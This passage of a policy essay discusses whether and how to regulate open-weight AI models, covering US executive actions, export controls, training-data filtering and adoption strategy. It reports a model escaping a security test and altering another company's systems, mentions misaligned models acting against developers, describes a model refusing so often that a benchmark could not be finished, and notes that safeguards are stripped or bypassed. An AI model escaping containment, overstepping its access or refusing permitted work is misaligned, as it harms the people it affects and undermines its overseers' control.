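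This is a drawback of strict safeguards, but closed developers could reduce it by giving vetted defenders less restricted access. Hugging Face would have needed such access before the attack. The example is also weak evidence about biology, where Dario Amodei, replying for Anthropic on 27 July, fears that a model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon but that developing a defence would take years.

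Amodei denied wanting to ban open models. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than America's and use it for permanent military superiority or deep repression. Publishing weights has little to do with this, and the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret for its army. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will be seriously misaligned, acting against their developers' intentions. Open models increase this risk because nobody can monitor their use or withdraw them, but banning American businesses from using them would hardly affect terrorists.

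He proposed keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stopping large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Chip controls address his first fear most directly, and testing addresses the second.

Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. The signatories have interests too, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, but neither side's motives settle the argument. Stout makes a more substantial objection, calling the chip restrictions "expensive speed bumps" that encourage Chinese firms to buy from Chinese suppliers. He also argues that American developers should first secure their own services against distillation, because they can see suspicious accounts, payments and patterns of questions long before any regulator can. Amodei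 could accept most of that and still want the government to punish companies that get around the defences.

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, the policy scholar Mark MacCarthy (2026) opposes a general ban on open models but wants the government to review them as it does closed ones. He argues that publishing a model's weights should not excuse its developer from reducing foreseeable risks. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason to test that version less.

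Testers can remove a model's safeguards themselves and measure what it can then do. This answers the objection that such tests are pointless because users can strip a published model's safeguards, sometimes within minutes. OpenAI did something similar before it published gpt-oss-120b in 2025, training the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. MacCarthy gives a weaker answer to the objection, which is that people can remove a closed model's safeguards too. A closed developer, however, can notice the problem and repair it.

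A harder problem is what to do when an open model fails, because copies spread around the world within minutes. MacCarthy points out that most people get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or run models on large cloud services, and that American law can reach both. Restricting access this way is more plausible for Kimi K3, which needs a server full of AI chips, than for a model that fits on a gaming card, though a foreign cloud company could still host either. Stout adds that existing law is a poor basis for a ban. Adding a company to the Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports to it but doesn't stop Americans from downloading its free files, and the main emergency-powers statute exempts informational materials. Congress would probably have to pass a new law.

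To address the risk from foreign developers, MacCarthy proposes an agreement with China on specific dangers such as biological weapons. He thinks Washington would have more leverage if every model had to pass the same tests before entering the American market. Amodei also thinks limited cooperation is possible, because a pandemic would threaten China too.

### What the United States has done

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026, after Mythos's hacking skills had alarmed officials. The order directs agencies to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, and to develop classified tests of cyber skills. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework,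 developers can give the government access to these models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

A May draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. If officials use the full 30 days to prepare defences, they add about a month to a buffer of four to seven months.

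The order says it does not authorise a licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a federal ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Both models were unavailable to the public until 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, then waited until July for approval to release the model widely. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without rules, court review or clear authority from Congress. The think tank often criticises the administration, but its description fits what happened to both companies.

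Officials completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found it still secret in September, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Outsiders know about it mainly from people familiar with it, who told the Wall Street Journal's Amrith Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, that it covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber skills and exempts open models from American companies.

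If this account is right, the review has two gaps. Officials look closely at a dangerous skill when it first appears, but not when an American developer makes it available to everyone. They also risk judging models by whether they are at the frontier, when the danger depends on a fixed level of capability. A model that is good enough to attack a hospital today will be just as good in a year, when it is no longer state of the art. The exemption has a rationale, since strict rules for American open models might lead businesses to use Chinese ones that no American agency has tested.

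Washington's main step against Chinese developers since August has been the November rule on rented computing, rather than a limit on the use of their models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that the rule took effect on 19 November, though the 90-day delay mentioned in press coverage may apply only to some provisions. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying American companies there. It could slow the training of the next Chinese models, but it cannot withdraw the weights of Kimi K3.

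### Can developers make published models safer?

A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests or try to keep it from learning dangerous skills. Refusals work reasonably well in closed models. In SaferAI's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that the testers could not finish the cyber benchmark. But Far.ai, another nonprofit, found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If a model's weights are open, users can retrain it not to refuse.

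Moonshot tried the second approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in October that the company had removed cyberattack material from the model's training, which cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. This doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But its predecessor had scored only 33 percent, so the removal eliminated about a sixth of the 57.5-point gain the new model would otherwise have made.

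Cyber skills are especially hard to remove from a model because they overlap with ordinary programming. Finding and repairing a flaw requires much of the same knowledge as attacking it. Dangerous biology is easier to separate from the rest of what a model learns. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models still lacked the dangerous knowledge after the team retrained them on 300 million tokens of such text, though they could use dangerous information that a user supplied in a question.

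That is much better than a safeguard that disappears in minutes. But by the usual rule, the retraining took about

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

A chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second could do that in under four hours. A determined group could use far more computing power, so we can't infer from the experiment how long the protection would last against such a group. Finding the right texts might be a bigger obstacle than the computing. Filtering is therefore more likely to stop amateurs than a well-funded laboratory.

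*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes deciding how openly to release each model based on evidence of its safety. Developers would restrict access to the most dangerous models and keep harmless ones free to download. The paper notes that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they retrain it, and that licence terms are hard to enforce. A tiered system would be most useful if it covered every leading developer, since one company may withhold a model as too dangerous when another has already made a similar one free to download. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

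### Competing by adoption

If a lead in models lasts only months, how quickly a country can use them matters more. In *What America Gets Wrong About the AI Race*, former Pentagon officials Horowitz and Plumb argue that the United States should compete by adopting AI as well as by developing it. Their argument follows from Horowitz's older theory that inventing a technology gives a country little if its organisations cannot change to use it. Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) likewise describes AI as a long effort, with no fixed end point, to bring useful tools to classrooms, factories and battlefields. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five races with China, including those to develop the best models, to integrate AI into national security organisations, and to integrate it into the economy.

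A simple sum illustrates the case for adoption:

lead in use = lead in models + rival's adoption time − own adoption time

Suppose the United States is four months ahead in models, but its army takes 24 months to put a new model to work and China's takes 18. China would then be two months ahead in use, because it would deploy an equivalent model after 22 months (4 + 18) rather than 24. If the American army cut its time to 12 months, the United States would lead by ten months. This 12-month gain is larger than most estimates of what better defences against distillation could provide. The Pentagon's quick work on the LUCAS drone suggests that such improvements are possible.

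Organisations adopt a technology gradually, and one that hurries may adopt it badly. China can also speed up adoption with the help of its own open models. Chip controls still help an adoption strategy because wide use takes many chips.

The main objection is that none of this stops a catastrophe. A terrorist who wants to release a virus needs to succeed only once, and is not trying to outperform the American army or economy. The objection is right about most adoption, since using AI to plan a factory's deliveries, for example, does not make the factory any safer from a pandemic.

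Cyber defence is a partial exception, because a hospital that adopts good AI security tools becomes harder to attack. The June order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such tools. Biological defence depends much more on masks, laboratories, monitoring and spare vaccine factories. Companies have little reason to pay for these before an outbreak, so governments would have to.
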